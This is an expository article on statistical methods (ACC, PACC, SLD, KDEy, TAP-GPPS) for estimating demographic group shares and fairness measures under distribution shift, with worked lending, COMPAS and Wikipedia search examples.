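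Suppose that 50 of the 500 rejected people in the auxiliary set are men, and that the classifier labels 80% of men and 10% of women as men. It would label 40 of the 50 men correctly on average, but 37 or 43 would be an ordinary result, so the bank might measure t, the share of men labelled as men, as 0.74 or 0.86. If men make up 60% of rejected people in the target set, CC gives 0.52. ACC then gives 0.66 if t is measured as 0.74, and 0.55 if it is measured as 0.86. With 500 men in the auxiliary set, an equally likely error in t would move the ACC estimate only to 0.62 or 0.59.

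With the weak proxy from the earlier example (t = 0.55, f = 0.45), CC gives 0.51 for the same target set. With a sample of 50 men, the bank could easily measure t as 0.48. ACC would then return (0.51 − 0.45) / (0.48 − 0.45), or 200%, which clipping reduces to 100%. Fabris and colleagues saw estimates this extreme even on Adult, where the true disparity was 0.3 and ACC sometimes estimated it as −1 or 1. The resulting errors of −1.3 and 0.7 are the largest possible in each direction.

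PACC is less affected on Adult because it uses probabilities, but it still divides by a similar difference. SLD does not require error rates, so it can use the whole auxiliary set to train the group classifier.

The size of the auxiliary set also matters, even when it represents the target set correctly. On CreditCard, ACC's MAE was 0.337 in the size protocol, where the auxiliary set had between 1,000 and 10,000 people, and 0.187 in the skewed-training protocol, which always used all 10,000. PACC's MAE fell from 0.299 to 0.130. Neither protocol includes a shift between the auxiliary and target sets, so most of this improvement probably comes from the larger auxiliary set.

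### Changing the group classifier

The results above use logistic regression to predict group membership. The researchers repeated every protocol with a support vector machine (SVM), another standard classifier. Changing the classifier made little difference for most methods but a large difference for SLD. The table compares the MAE with each classifier on CreditCard when the auxiliary set is skewed.

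| | Logistic regression | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.429 | 0.428 |
| PCC | 0.204 | 0.209 |
| ACC | 0.535 | 0.531 |
| PACC | 0.512 | 0.542 |
| SLD | 0.171 | 0.445 |
| HDy | 0.222 | 0.246 |
| No-shift baseline | 0.210 | 0.210 |

With the SVM, SLD's error is more than twice the baseline's, and no method does noticeably better than the baseline. Under the same protocol on COMPAS, the SVM raises SLD's error from 0.160 to 0.297, also worse than the baseline. On Adult, where the features are more informative, the error rises only from 0.081 to 0.095.

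The likely cause is the quality of the SVM's probabilities. An SVM produces scores, which the researchers converted into probabilities with Platt scaling, a technique that fits an S-shaped curve assigning a probability to each score. According to *Classifier Calibration* (2021), the curve's fixed shape pushes probabilities away from the middle and can make them overconfident. Overconfidence biases SLD's estimate, as the earlier example showed. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes the need for calibrated probabilities as a limiting assumption of this approach.

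The other methods' results support this explanation. ACC, PACC and HDy do not need calibrated probabilities. PCC averages the probabilities directly, but those that are too high can largely offset those that are too low.

More data with known groups reduces the problem but does not remove it. In the target-set protocol, where the auxiliary set for CreditCard has 10,000 people, using the SVM raises SLD's error from 0.190 to 0.243. Better calibration may also help. The 2019 paper found that SLD's approach, combined with a suitable calibration method, outperformed two rival corrections on diverse data sets. A bank whose survey is too small for calibration could instead run SLD with two different group classifiers. If the estimates differ widely, at least one is wrong, and the bank should not report either as a precise figure.

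### The price of correcting when nothing has shifted

A correction adds noise even when there is no shift to correct. The auxiliary-size protocol measures this noise, because its auxiliary and target sets differ only by chance in their mix of groups, features and outcomes. The table shows the MAE with logistic regression.

| | Adult | COMPAS | CreditCard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.120 | 0.353 | 0.177 |
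| PCC | 0.012 | 0.030 | 0.016 |
| ACC | 0.083 | 0.381 | 0.337 |
| PACC | 0.055 | 0.265 | 0.299 |
| SLD | 0.025 | 0.135 | 0.053 |
| HDy | 0.047 | 0.108 | 0.057 |
| No-shift baseline | 0.013 | 0.029 | 0.016 |

On COMPAS, SLD has an error of 13.5 points, compared with 2.9 for the baseline. PCC is as accurate as the baseline on all three data sets, because the population does not change in these tests and PCC's probabilities still fit it. CC is inaccurate even without distribution shift.

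The two protocols that alter the classifier's training data lead to similar rankings of the methods. On Adult, every method except CC has an MAE of 0.03 or less. CC underestimates the disparity when the true value is low and overestimates it when the true value is high. On COMPAS, SLD errs by about 0.115 in both protocols, compared with less than 0.03 for PCC and the baseline.

With logistic regression, SLD had the lowest error on every data set in both protocols with a shift, but PCC and the baseline both had lower error than SLD on every data set in the three protocols without one. An auditor therefore needs some idea of how much the population has changed to choose a method from these results.

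The results roughly indicate how much the disparity must change before correction reduces error. The baseline's error is approximately the size of that change. On COMPAS with a full auxiliary set, SLD's error is about 0.11 without a shift and averages 0.17 across the large shifts. SLD would therefore probably be less accurate than the baseline if the disparity had changed by less than about 11 points, and more accurate if it had changed by well over 17. The corresponding range is about 1 to 6 points on Adult and 5 to 19 on CreditCard. These ranges are approximate, partly because the target sets in the shift protocol were smaller, which adds noise to SLD's estimates.

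Fabris and colleagues recommend SLD, especially when nobody has carefully studied how the population differs from the auxiliary set. Their results support this advice for data like Adult, where unnecessary correction makes estimates about 1 point worse and correction after a large shift makes them 34 points better. The case is weaker for COMPAS, where correction makes estimates about 11 points worse when it is unnecessary and about 18 points better after a large shift. A bank can check which data set its own resembles by cross-validating on the auxiliary set to measure how well the features predict group membership.

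### How closely the tests resemble an audit

The researchers imposed the shifts themselves, in a way that favours SLD, ACC and PACC. To change the share of men among rejected people, they drew rejected men and rejected women at random in different proportions. Apart from chance, each group's features therefore have the same distribution as before, as the within-decision assumption requires. Changes in real populations often violate this assumption, and the experiments don't measure how biased the corrections are when that happens. They only measure how much noise the corrections add when the assumption holds.

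Many of the shifts are also larger than would normally occur between annual audits. The protocol gives equal weight to every share from 0% to 100%, so a population in which all the rejected people are men counts as much as one that has barely changed. A lender whose disparity moves by 3 or 4 points a year would benefit much less from a correction than the average errors suggest. Very large differences are more plausible between a voluntary survey and the full population, or between two cities.

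In the target-set protocol, the auxiliary sets for Adult and CreditCard are much larger than most voluntary surveys. The auxiliary-set protocol, with 1,000 people, is closer to what a bank faces when it has to ask customers for their race or sex. SLD's error on Adult is 0.081 in the auxiliary-set protocol, compared with 0.055 in the target-set protocol.

All the tests involve two groups, and the smaller one makes up about a third or more of each original data set. For COMPAS, the researchers kept only Black and white defendants. If a bank audited several racial groups and one made up 2% of its applicants, it would have to estimate smaller shares from fewer examples. Jaenich and colleagues later extended the approach to more than two groups in search results.

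The data are also old, ranging from 1994 to 2014. Methods can still be compared on the same records, but applicants' features may now predict sex or race better or worse than they did then. Fabris and colleagues also did not test the methods on changes over time within the data. Reoffence rates in COMPAS rise sharply between 2013 and 2014 for both Black and white defendants, but the researchers call this shift spurious.

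### Group estimates and guesses about individuals

A tool for estimating a group's share can be misused to guess which individuals belong to the group. Researchers designed BISG to measure health care disparities across a population, but the US government later used it to identify individual car-loan borrowers who might be eligible for settlement money. Wrong guesses about a person's gender or race can cause harm, and some people object to others labeling them at all.

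Fabris and colleagues argue that good group estimates need not come with good guesses about individuals. They tested this on Adult under both shift protocols, by comparing each method's error in estimating the share of men with the quality of its guesses about each person's sex. They measured the guesses by accuracy, the proportion that are correct, and by the F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

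When the classifier predicts whether someone is a man, TP is the number of men it labels correctly, FP is the number of women it labels as men, and FN is the number of men it labels as women. The score is 1 if every prediction is correct and 0 if the classifier identifies no men correctly.

PACC estimated the share of men almost as accurately as SLD and far more accurately than CC. It classified individuals exactly as well as CC, because it corrects the total without changing anyone's label. In some tests, these classifications were worse than random.

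In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, ACC likewise corrects the count of group members from 205 to the true 150, but it does not identify which 85 of the 205 labels are wrong.

SLD is different because it updates each person's probability. It improved the group estimates and the individual guesses, though the individual guesses became unreliable after large shifts. When few men remained in the target set, it labelled almost nobody as a man. If men make up 5% of a sample and the features are weak, nearly everyone is more likely to be a woman than a man, so a classifier can label everyone a woman and be 95% accurate. Its F1 score for men would be 0, yet the average of its probabilities could still be close to 5%.

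These results show that a correction adds little or nothing to what someone could already guess about individuals, but not that the system protects anyone's privacy. To use PACC, the bank still has to build a group classifier, which an employee could run on a single customer. If the features predict group membership well, many of the guesses will be right.

Those features also make the group estimates precise. With a weak proxy, guesses about individuals are poor, but the bank would need about a hundred times as many people to offset a tenfold amplification of errors, as in the earlier example. Few banks could collect that much group data, and doing so would create its own privacy risk.

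There is also a theoretical limit to how far estimating group prevalence can be separated from inferring individual membership. Moreo (2025) proves in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that a perfect quantifier would provide a calibrated probability for every individual. The proof applies the quantifier to all the people who receive the same score from a classifier. If 60% of them belong to the group, then 0.60 is a calibrated probability for each. A guess that a particular person is a member would still have a 40% chance of being wrong. But a perfect quantifier could also estimate the share in a set of one person, and that estimate, either 0 or 1, would reveal whether the person belongs to the group.

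Real quantifiers are far from perfect, but Moreo turned the proof into a working method that estimates the share among people with similar scores and converts the results into individual probabilities. A bank's ability to keep group estimates separate from individual ones therefore depends partly on who can run the quantifier and on how small a set of people they can run it on. Fabris and colleagues leave formal privacy guarantees to future work, but suggest that methods could be trained to estimate group shares accurately while guessing poorly about individuals.

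## Estimating group shares in search rankings

A bank's loan classifier divides applicants into two sets, accepted and rejected, so an auditor needs only two corrections. A search engine selects a different set of items for every query. In Jaenich and colleagues' example, recruiters enter a job description on a recruiting platform and receive a list of candidates, best match first. Recruiters pay most attention to the top of the list, so the platform's operator wants to compare each group's share of the top results with a target, such as its share of all candidates who suit the job. Only some candidates have stated their race or age, so the operator has to estimate these shares, and it needs a separate estimate for each query because one recruiter's wording may favour a group that another's does not.

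### How relevance changes the members of a group

Few of the people who stated their group suit any particular job, but most of the people in the search results do. Let Q = 1 for candidates who are relevant to the query and Q = 0 for the rest. The features within group s are then a mixture of two distributions:

Pr(X | S = s) = Pr(X | S = s, Q = 1) Pr(Q = 1 | S = s) + Pr(X | S = s, Q = 0) Pr(Q = 0 | S = s)

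Most members of each group are irrelevant to the query in the labelled data but relevant to it in the search results. The distribution of features within each group therefore differs between the two sets, so the assumption of prior probability shift fails even if the platform's users have not changed. Jaenich and colleagues treat this as sample selection bias, with the selection acting on the target set (the search results).

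In their example, a search returns 100 candidates. The classifier labels 40 of them as members of a minority group, but the true number is 30. Suppose the classifier has a true positive rate of t = 0.80 and a false positive rate of f = 0.10 across the whole platform. ACC then gives (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.70, or 43%, which is further from the true 30% than the uncorrected 40%. Candidates for the same job have similar training and work histories whatever their group, so the classifier may distinguish between groups less accurately among them. If t = 0.75 and f = 0.25 among these candidates, ACC with these rates gives (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.50, which is the true 30%.

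Selection by relevance also causes problems when it determines which documents are labelled. Molinari, Esuli and Sebastiani (2022), in *Active learning and the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker algorithm*, tested SLD on documents that an algorithm had chosen for labelling because they looked relevant. SLD failed to improve the classifier's probabilities because of how the chosen documents were distributed, rather than how far the class shares had shifted.

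### A new correction for each query

The remedy is to select the labelled items in the same way as the search results:

1. Split the labelled items into two parts, and train the group classifier on one of them, once for all queries. The other part is the correction pool.
2. When a query arrives, run it on the unlabelled items to get the search results.
3. Run the same query on the correction pool with the same search engine.
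4. Learn the correction from the items that the query retrieves from the pool.
5. Apply it to the search results.

On a desktop computer, KDEy took 1.6 milliseconds to learn each query's correction and 6.4 milliseconds to make each estimate, so a platform could run it alongside ordinary searches.

The correction solves the same kind of linear system as ACC with several groups:

t = Mp

Here p lists the unknown group shares in the search results. The vector t, which is different from the rate t above, is the classifier's average output over those results. M has one column for each group, which holds the average output over that group's members among the items retrieved from the pool. For ACC, the output is a predicted label, and the example becomes:

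0.40 = 0.75p₁ + 0.25p₂

0.60 = 0.25p₁ + 0.75p₂

The solution is p₁ = 0.30 and p₂ = 0.70. PACC returns the valid shares that bring Mp closest to t. KDEy estimates its densities from the same retrieved items.

The two retrieved sets match only approximately. The top 1,000 results from 3.25 million items are the best one in 3,250, while the top 1,000 from a pool of 10,000 are the best one in ten, so many results from the smaller pool will have little to do with the query. The method also learns one correction from up to 1,000 items and applies it to both the top 50 and the top 1,000 results, although the top 50 are more relevant.

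Jaenich and colleagues call this the first approach that makes quantification robust to sample selection bias. *SALt* (Molinari and Esuli, 2023) is a partial precedent. It adapts SLD to reviews in which experts search a large collection for relevant documents and an algorithm chooses what they read next. The method helps decide when to stop reading, but it does not estimate group shares in a ranking.

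### Two measures of fairness in a ranking

Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, proposed measures that compare group shares at several depths of a ranking and give more weight to the top. Jaenich and colleagues use two of them, with cut-offs k at the top 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 results. The normalised discounted difference (rND) handles one group against everyone else:

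rND = (1/Z) Σₖ |pₖ − p\*| / log₂ k

Here pₖ is the group's share of the top k results, p\* is its target share, and Z is the sum of the weights 1/log₂ k. The normalised discounted Kullback–Leibler divergence (rKL) handles any number of groups:

rKL = (1/Z) Σₖ D(pₖ ‖ p\*) / log₂ k, where D(p ‖ q) = Σₛ pₛ log(pₛ / qₛ)

In this formula pₖ and p\* list the shares of all the groups. Both measures are zero when every cut-off has the target shares.

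Suppose a group makes up 30% of all suitable candidates, but only 10% of the top 50, 15% of the top 100 and 25% of the top 500. Its share reaches 30% in the top 1,000. The top 50 get about a third of the total weight and the top 1,000 about a fifth. The rND is 0.118, and the rKL, with natural logarithms, is 0.057. Neither score shows whether the group has too many places or too few, so an auditor should report the shares too.

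*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, a 2019 paper on LinkedIn's candidate search, uses a close variant of rKL that compares the shares at every position in the list.

Evaluators also have to choose the target. Jaenich and colleagues use the groups' true shares among all relevant items. A platform that does not know its users' groups would have to estimate those shares too, adding an error that their test leaves out. It could instead use an external target. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition to rank Wikipedia articles that need editing. Wikipedia covers some regions and groups poorly, so a target based only on existing articles would reward systems for repeating the imbalance. The organisers averaged the groups' shares among relevant articles with their shares of the world population for location,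 and with equal shares for gender.

### Correcting the score instead of the shares

An earlier approach computes the fairness score from predicted labels and then corrects it. In *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information*, Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) first prove that this correction is impossible without further assumptions, using two imaginary rankings. In the first, everyone gets a random score between 0 and 2 regardless of group, and the classifier labels as group members exactly those who score at least 1. In the second, group members score between 1 and 2, everyone else between 0 and 1, and the classifier labels everyone correctly. An auditor who has only the scores and predicted labels cannot tell the two rankings apart, even though the first is perfectly fair and the second is as unfair as possible.

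Ghazimatin and colleagues then derive a correction for each of two assumptions. The first is that, among people of the same group, the predicted label is unrelated to the ranking score, which is plausible if the classifier guesses gender from first names and the ranking uses test results. The true rND is then the measured one divided by t − f, as in ACC. The second is that people with the same predicted label have the same distribution of scores whatever their true group. The true rND is then the measured one multiplied by a − b, where a is the probability that someone with the label belongs to the group and b is the same probability for someone without the label.

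The two corrections move the score in opposite directions. With t = 0.80, f = 0.10 and a group that makes up 40% of the population, t − f is 0.70 and a − b is 0.71. Under one assumption, dividing by t − f raises a measured rND of 0.10 to 0.14. Under the other, multiplying by a − b lowers it to 0.07. To check which assumption holds, the auditor needs a sample of people whose true group, predicted label and score are all known.

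Dividing by t − f greatly reduced the error in two tests where the data suited this correction. Ghazimatin and colleagues ranked authors on the Goodreads website by number of fans and guessed their gender from first names. They also ranked English and German footballers by market value and guessed their nationality from surnames. They constructed rankings to satisfy the other assumption, but the corrected rND was still inaccurate on a data set of about 2,000 fictional employees, probably because the data set was too small to measure the error rates reliably.

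Text search is a harder case because the words of an article determine both its predicted group and its rank. The corrections also handle only two groups. Ghazimatin and colleagues suggest comparing each group in turn with all the others combined. This has the same weakness as running ACC one group at a time, because the mix of those other groups can change from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

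### Tests on Wikipedia articles

Jaenich and colleagues tested their method on the competition's collection of 6.5 million English Wikipedia articles and 97 queries. They estimated group shares by the location an article concerns, the gender of its subject and the age of its topic. The group labels come mainly from Wikidata, a database that volunteers maintain. Almost all biographies have a recorded gender, but only 74% of people on Wikidata have a recorded country of citizenship. Ekstrand and colleagues could not easily tell whether the gaps favour some regions.

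The researchers put half of the articles in the target set and drew the labelled articles from the other half. They trained a logistic regression classifier on 500 articles per group and tried correction pools of six sizes, from 10,000 to 3.25 million articles. The table gives the average error in rKL for the smallest pool, the most realistic size. The no-shift baseline here is the group shares among the labelled articles that the same query retrieves.

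| | Location | Gender | Age of topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-shift baseline | 0.188 | 0.305 | 0.213 |
| CC | 0.212 | 0.068 | 0.173 |
| PACC | 0.298 | 0.064 | 0.285 |
| KDEy | 0.132 | 0.037 | 0.129 |

KDEy has the lowest error on all three attributes, 25% to 46% lower than CC's, and these differences are statistically significant. But its errors vary widely between queries. For location, their standard deviation is 0.181, larger than the average error. The skewed candidate list in the earlier example had an rKL of only 0.057, so errors of this size could hide a substantial imbalance in a single query's results.

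PACC does worse than CC on location and age of topic, even though it uses the same query-matched articles as KDEy. The researchers suspect that the query retrieves too few labelled articles to measure PACC's error rates well. PACC does beat CC when they measure the error in each group's share relative to its true size:

Relative error = (1/n) Σₛ |p̂ₛ − pₛ| / pₛ

Here n is the number of groups and p̂ₛ is the estimate of pₛ. This measure gives much more weight to small groups than rKL does. Suppose a group should have 5% of the results and has 1%, but the platform estimates 4%. The estimate is four times the true share, but the rKL at that cut-off only changes from 0.025 to 0.001. An auditor concerned mainly with a small minority could therefore prefer PACC to CC, even though PACC has larger rKL errors.

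To compare KDEy with the earlier corrections, the researchers reduced each attribute to two groups and measured the error in rND. The two corrections from Ghazimatin and colleagues had the same errors after rounding, so they share a row.

| | Africa or elsewhere | Women or others | Before 1900 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-shift baseline | 0.014 | 0.047 | 0.040 |
| CC | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.025 |
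| PACC | 0.043 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| Ghazimatin and colleagues | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| KDEy | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.017 |

KDEy again has the lowest errors, but its advantage over CC is not statistically significant for any of the three attributes. Jaenich and colleagues suggest that the classifier was already so accurate with two groups that KDEy had little error to correct. The evidence for preferring KDEy to CC therefore comes from the tests with several groups.

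The researchers did not test a version of KDEy that learns its correction from the whole pool, so neither table shows how much of KDEy's advantage comes from matching the query. When they used query-matched error rates in the corrections from Ghazimatin and colleagues, the errors rose, from 0.028 to at least 0.042 for age of topic. Enlarging the pool makes the retrieved articles more relevant, but it did little to improve KDEy or PACC. The researchers take this as a sign that the methods are robust and need only a moderate amount of labelling. It could also mean that query matching helps less than the theory suggests.

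The shift in the test is artificial too. Both halves of the collection have almost the same mix of groups, so the researchers created a difference by keeping at most 200 labelled articles per group for each query. If a query retrieved 700, 200 and 100 articles from three groups, the cap would reduce the largest group's share from 70% to 40%. This disadvantages the no-shift baseline, which reports the capped shares. The cap also does not reproduce what happens when candidates choose whether to state their group. If candidates who state their group differ from equally suitable candidates who don't, running the same query on both sets will not remove the difference.

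A hiring platform would also face a harder classification task, because job applications may contain much weaker clues about a person's group than the encyclopedia articles used in the test. Those articles often state where their subject came from and use "he" or "she". KDEy would still return a single figure for each query, without a margin of error, so a recruiter's results could appear skewed when only the estimate was wrong.

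## When outcome rates change within groups

A bank that records its customers' sex can compare the acceptance rates of men and women by counting, but it will not know for years whether this year's borrowers repay. In the meantime, the economy may improve for one group and worsen for the other, changing their repayment rates. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) studies how such changes affect the three fairness measures. It gives the example of a hospital that trained a model to predict a disease using data from 2019 patients. By 2023, the disease has become much more common in one demographic group but not in another, and the hospital wants to know whether its model is still fair.

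### A separate shift for each group

Let πₛ be the outcome rate of group s, Pr(Y = 1 | S = s). (It is unrelated to the probability π(x) in earlier sections.) Under group-conditional prior probability shift, πₛ can change by a different amount in each group, but the features keep their distribution among people with the same group and outcome:

Pr(X | Y = y, S = s) in the old data = Pr(X | Y = y, S = s) in the target set

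For example, women who would repay must have the same mix of incomes and debts as before. The groups' shares of applicants can change too.

Ordinary prior probability shift in the outcome requires the distribution of features among good borrowers as a whole to stay the same. This condition fails if women become a larger share of good borrowers and have shorter credit histories than men. The group-conditional version allows this change.

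### How the three measures respond

Let TPRₛ and FPRₛ be the shares of group s's good and bad borrowers, respectively, whom the loan classifier accepts. They differ from t and f, which described the classifier that guesses a person's group. The loan classifier's decision depends only on features and possibly group, so neither TPRₛ nor FPRₛ changes under this kind of shift. Equalized odds compares only these rates between groups, so the shift doesn't change whether the classifier violates it or by how much.

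The acceptance rate combines the two rates in proportions that depend on πₛ:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = s) = πₛTPRₛ + (1 − πₛ)FPRₛ

The first term counts accepted good borrowers and the second counts accepted bad ones. The predictive value, which is the share of accepted people who repay, is the first term divided by the total:

Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, Ŷ = 1) = πₛTPRₛ / [πₛTPRₛ + (1 − πₛ)FPRₛ]

Suppose the classifier accepts 80% of borrowers who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in both groups, and that 50% of each group would repay. The share who would repay later falls to 30% in group S = 1 and rises to 60% in group S = 0.

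| | Both groups, before | Group S = 1, after | Group S = 0, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome rate | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Accepted people who repay | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The classifier satisfied all three measures before the shift. It still satisfies equalized odds afterwards, but acceptance rates differ by 18 points and predictive values by 23, even though the bank has changed nothing.

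The acceptance rate changes by a constant fraction of the change in the outcome rate, TPRₛ − FPRₛ, which is 0.6 here. The change in predictive value also depends on the initial outcome rate. The predictive value rises from 0.80 to 0.83 when the outcome rate rises from 0.50 to 0.55, but from 0.17 to 0.31 when the outcome rate rises from 0.05 to 0.10. Predictive parity is therefore especially sensitive to such changes when the outcome is rare.

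### The same pattern in court records

An error in the COMPAS data provides a real example of the outcome rate changing while little else does. The news organisation ProPublica followed defendants until the spring of 2016 to find out who had reoffended within two years. It should have dropped everyone assessed after 1 April 2014, because it had not observed them for long enough. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that it dropped only the people in this group who had not reoffended. The file therefore contained 998 extra reoffenders, which raised the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

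In this data, the positive outcome is reoffending, and the positive decision is a medium or high risk score, labeled "high risk" in the table.

| | Black defendants, corrected file | Black defendants, original file | White defendants, corrected file | White defendants, original file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 43% | 51% | 30% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
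| High risk who reoffended | 55% | 63% | 49% | 59% |
| Low risk who did not | 73% | 65% | 78% | 71% |

The error added only people who had reoffended, so the false positive rates did not change. The true positive rate barely changed, because 62% of the extra reoffenders had high risk scores, compared with 63% of the other reoffenders. The predictive values changed by 7 to 10 percentage points.

### When parity survives

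If two groups have equal acceptance rates before a shift, they have equal rates afterwards only if both rates change by the same amount. With π′ₛ as the new outcome rate, this means:

(π′₁ − π₁)(TPR₁ − FPR₁) = (π′₀ − π₀)(TPR₀ − FPR₀)

This is the basis of Asiaee and Aryan's impossibility theorem. A classifier cannot satisfy demographic parity both before and after the outcome rates change unless it is useless, meaning that it accepts good and bad borrowers at the same rate in every group, or the two changes balance as the equation requires. In the bank example, TPRₛ − FPRₛ is 0.6 in both groups, so parity holds after the shift only if both outcome rates move by the same number of points. The equation also covers a case that the theorem omits, in which the classifier is useless for only one group and the other group's outcome rate stays the same.

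In a remark before the theorem, Asiaee and Aryan write that parity also survives when both outcome rates change by the same proportion. That is true only if the groups have equal false positive rates. Suppose parity holds and both outcome rates are then multiplied by c. The acceptance-rate formula gives the new gap:

(1 − c)(FPR₁ − FPR₀)

Suppose the classifier accepts 80% of good borrowers and 20% of bad ones in one group, and 70% and 30% in the other. If half of each group would repay, the classifier accepts 50% of both groups. If both repayment rates fall to 25%, it accepts 35% of the first group and 40% of the second, a gap of 5 percentage points. A bank that relied on the remark after a recession that halved both repayment rates would miss this gap.

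The condition for predictive parity is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that an accepted person repays are:

[πₛ / (1 − πₛ)] × [TPRₛ / FPRₛ]

The second factor stays fixed, so predictive parity still holds if the odds of repayment are multiplied by the same number in both groups. In the bank example, the odds rose from 1 to 1.5 in group S = 0 and fell from 1 to 0.43 in group S = 1.

### When error rates change too

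All these results assume that the distribution of features among good borrowers, and among bad borrowers, stays the same. Medical researchers disagree about how far to rely on the equivalent assumption for diagnostic tests. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises treating a test's error rates as stable for practical purposes, while noting that they can vary with how common the disease is. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes how they vary when a disease becomes rarer because everyone's underlying risk has fallen. The remaining patients tend to have milder cases, and the test misses more of them. It also gives fewer false alarms, because healthy people are now further from the threshold for the disease.

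The same can happen in lending. Suppose a quarter of group S = 1 has weak finances, a quarter shaky, a quarter sound and a quarter strong. Only people with sound or strong finances repay. The classifier accepts 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% of people in these categories, respectively, so it again accepts 80% of good borrowers and 20% of bad ones. A recession then moves half the people in each of the top three categories down one category.

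| | Before | After, predicted with fixed error rates | After, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome rate | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| True positive rate | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.767 |
| False positive rate | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.180 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.500 | 0.425 | 0.400 |

Fewer of the remaining good borrowers have strong finances, so the classifier accepts fewer of them. If the recession did not affect the other group, the classifier no longer satisfies equalized odds, and the acceptance gap is 10 points instead of the predicted 7.5. The assumption is more plausible when people enter or leave the applicant pool according to their outcome than when everyone's circumstances change.

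### Estimating outcome rates before the outcomes arrive

If the assumption holds, the bank can estimate the new outcome rates from features alone. The loan classifier can even act as its own quantifier. The bank observes that it now accepts 38% of group S = 1 and knows the error rates from old data, so ACC gives:

π₁ = (0.38 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.30

The bank can then calculate that about 63% of the accepted members will repay, years before it can check. It can also estimate the share of all its decisions that will turn out to be wrong:

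Error rate = Σₛ Pr(S = s) [πₛ(1 − TPRₛ) + (1 − πₛ)FPRₛ]

A classifier that accepts 90% of a group's good borrowers and 40% of its bad ones misclassifies 25% of the group when half would repay, but 31% when only 30% would. Asiaee and Aryan prove that an estimate of this error rate approaches the true value as both data sets grow.

Where some new outcomes are available, an auditor can measure the rates directly, without assuming that features have stayed the same. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts*, did this with US income data. They trained classifiers on the Adult data from the 1990s and tested them on data from the 2010s. From 1,000 people in the newer data, they estimated that the share with high incomes differed by 14.0 percentage points between men and women. The true difference was 14.7. An estimate this close was lucky, since an error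 of about 3 points would be typical for a sample of that size.

Roh and colleagues used the estimate to resample the old training data until its groups had the new difference in outcome rates, then applied existing algorithms for training fair classifiers. In this test, the algorithms performed better with the resampling than without it. A lender could not apply the method straight away, because a sample of new loans has no outcomes yet.

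### Restoring demographic parity with TAP-GPPS

A bank committed to demographic parity has to adjust its decisions after a shift. Asiaee and Aryan propose a procedure called TAP-GPPS, which has four steps:

1. Train a model on the old data to predict the probability that each person will repay, and calibrate it.
2. Estimate each group's new outcome rate with SLD or BBSE, using only that group's members.
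3. Update each person's probability with Bayes' rule to reflect the new rate for their group.
4. Choose an acceptance rate, and give each group the cut-off that produces it. Repeat for other acceptance rates and keep the one with the lowest estimated error.

In the bank example, two applicants from different groups might both have had a 60% probability of repaying before the shift. After the shift, the applicant from group S = 0 has a 69% probability and the one from group S = 1 has a 39% probability. To accept both groups at the same rate, the bank has to set a lower cut-off for group S = 1.

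Asiaee and Aryan tested the procedure on artificial data in which the groups' outcome rates swapped, from 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.3. They compared it with a simpler method that equalises acceptance rates without steps 2 and 3. The equalized-odds gap in the table is the difference in true positive rates plus the difference in false positive rates.

| | Accuracy | Acceptance gap | Equalized-odds gap | Predictive-value gap |
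|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.827 | 0.106 | 0.029 | 0.144 |
| Equal acceptance only | 0.810 | 0.023 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| TAP-GPPS with SLD | 0.810 | 0.020 | 0.152 | 0.229 |
| TAP-GPPS with BBSE | 0.811 | 0.020 | 0.154 | 0.228 |

The simpler method does almost as well because the Bayes update never changes the order of people within a group. If the bank accepts the top 40% of each group, it accepts the same people with or without the update. The new outcome rates affect only which acceptance rate the bank chooses. A bank with a fixed number of loans to give could therefore restore parity without a quantifier.

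Equalising acceptance rates to achieve parity also made the equalized-odds gap five times as large and widened the gap in predictive values by more than half. An auditor using equalized odds would not have needed to adjust anything, so auditors should choose a measure before making corrections.

On Adult, Asiaee and Aryan created three shifts by resampling people with the same sex and income category, so the assumption holds by construction.

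| Outcome rates after the shift | Acceptance gap, no adjustment | Acceptance gap, TAP-GPPS | Accuracy, TAP-GPPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 25% | 0.149 | 0.004 | 0.850 |
| 15% and 40% | 0.189 | 0.013 | 0.821 |
| 8% and 45% | 0.216 | 0.006 | 0.806 |

Without adjustment, accuracy was 0.855 after the first shift and 0.846 after the second, so parity lowered it by half a point in one case and 2.5 points in the other. This fits Roh and colleagues' result that demographic parity reduces accuracy more when outcome rates differ more between groups.

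TAP-GPPS requires each applicant's group when the bank makes its decision, not just for a later audit. A US car lender that is not allowed to collect applicants' race therefore could not use TAP-GPPS with race as the group.

### Proportional equality

Equal acceptance rates may be the wrong goal if the groups' true outcome rates differ. US employment guidelines treat a selection process as suspect when one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. Biswas and Mukherjee (2019) argue in *Fairness Through the Lens of Proportional Equality* that a fixed threshold cannot suit every population. If 60% of one group and 80% of the other would repay a loan, a perfect classifier accepts exactly those people, and the ratio of its acceptance rates is 0.75, below the 80% threshold.

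They propose to compare the ratio of acceptance rates with the ratio of outcome rates. With Aₛ as the acceptance rate of group s, the measure is:

|π₁ / π₀ − A₁ / A₀|

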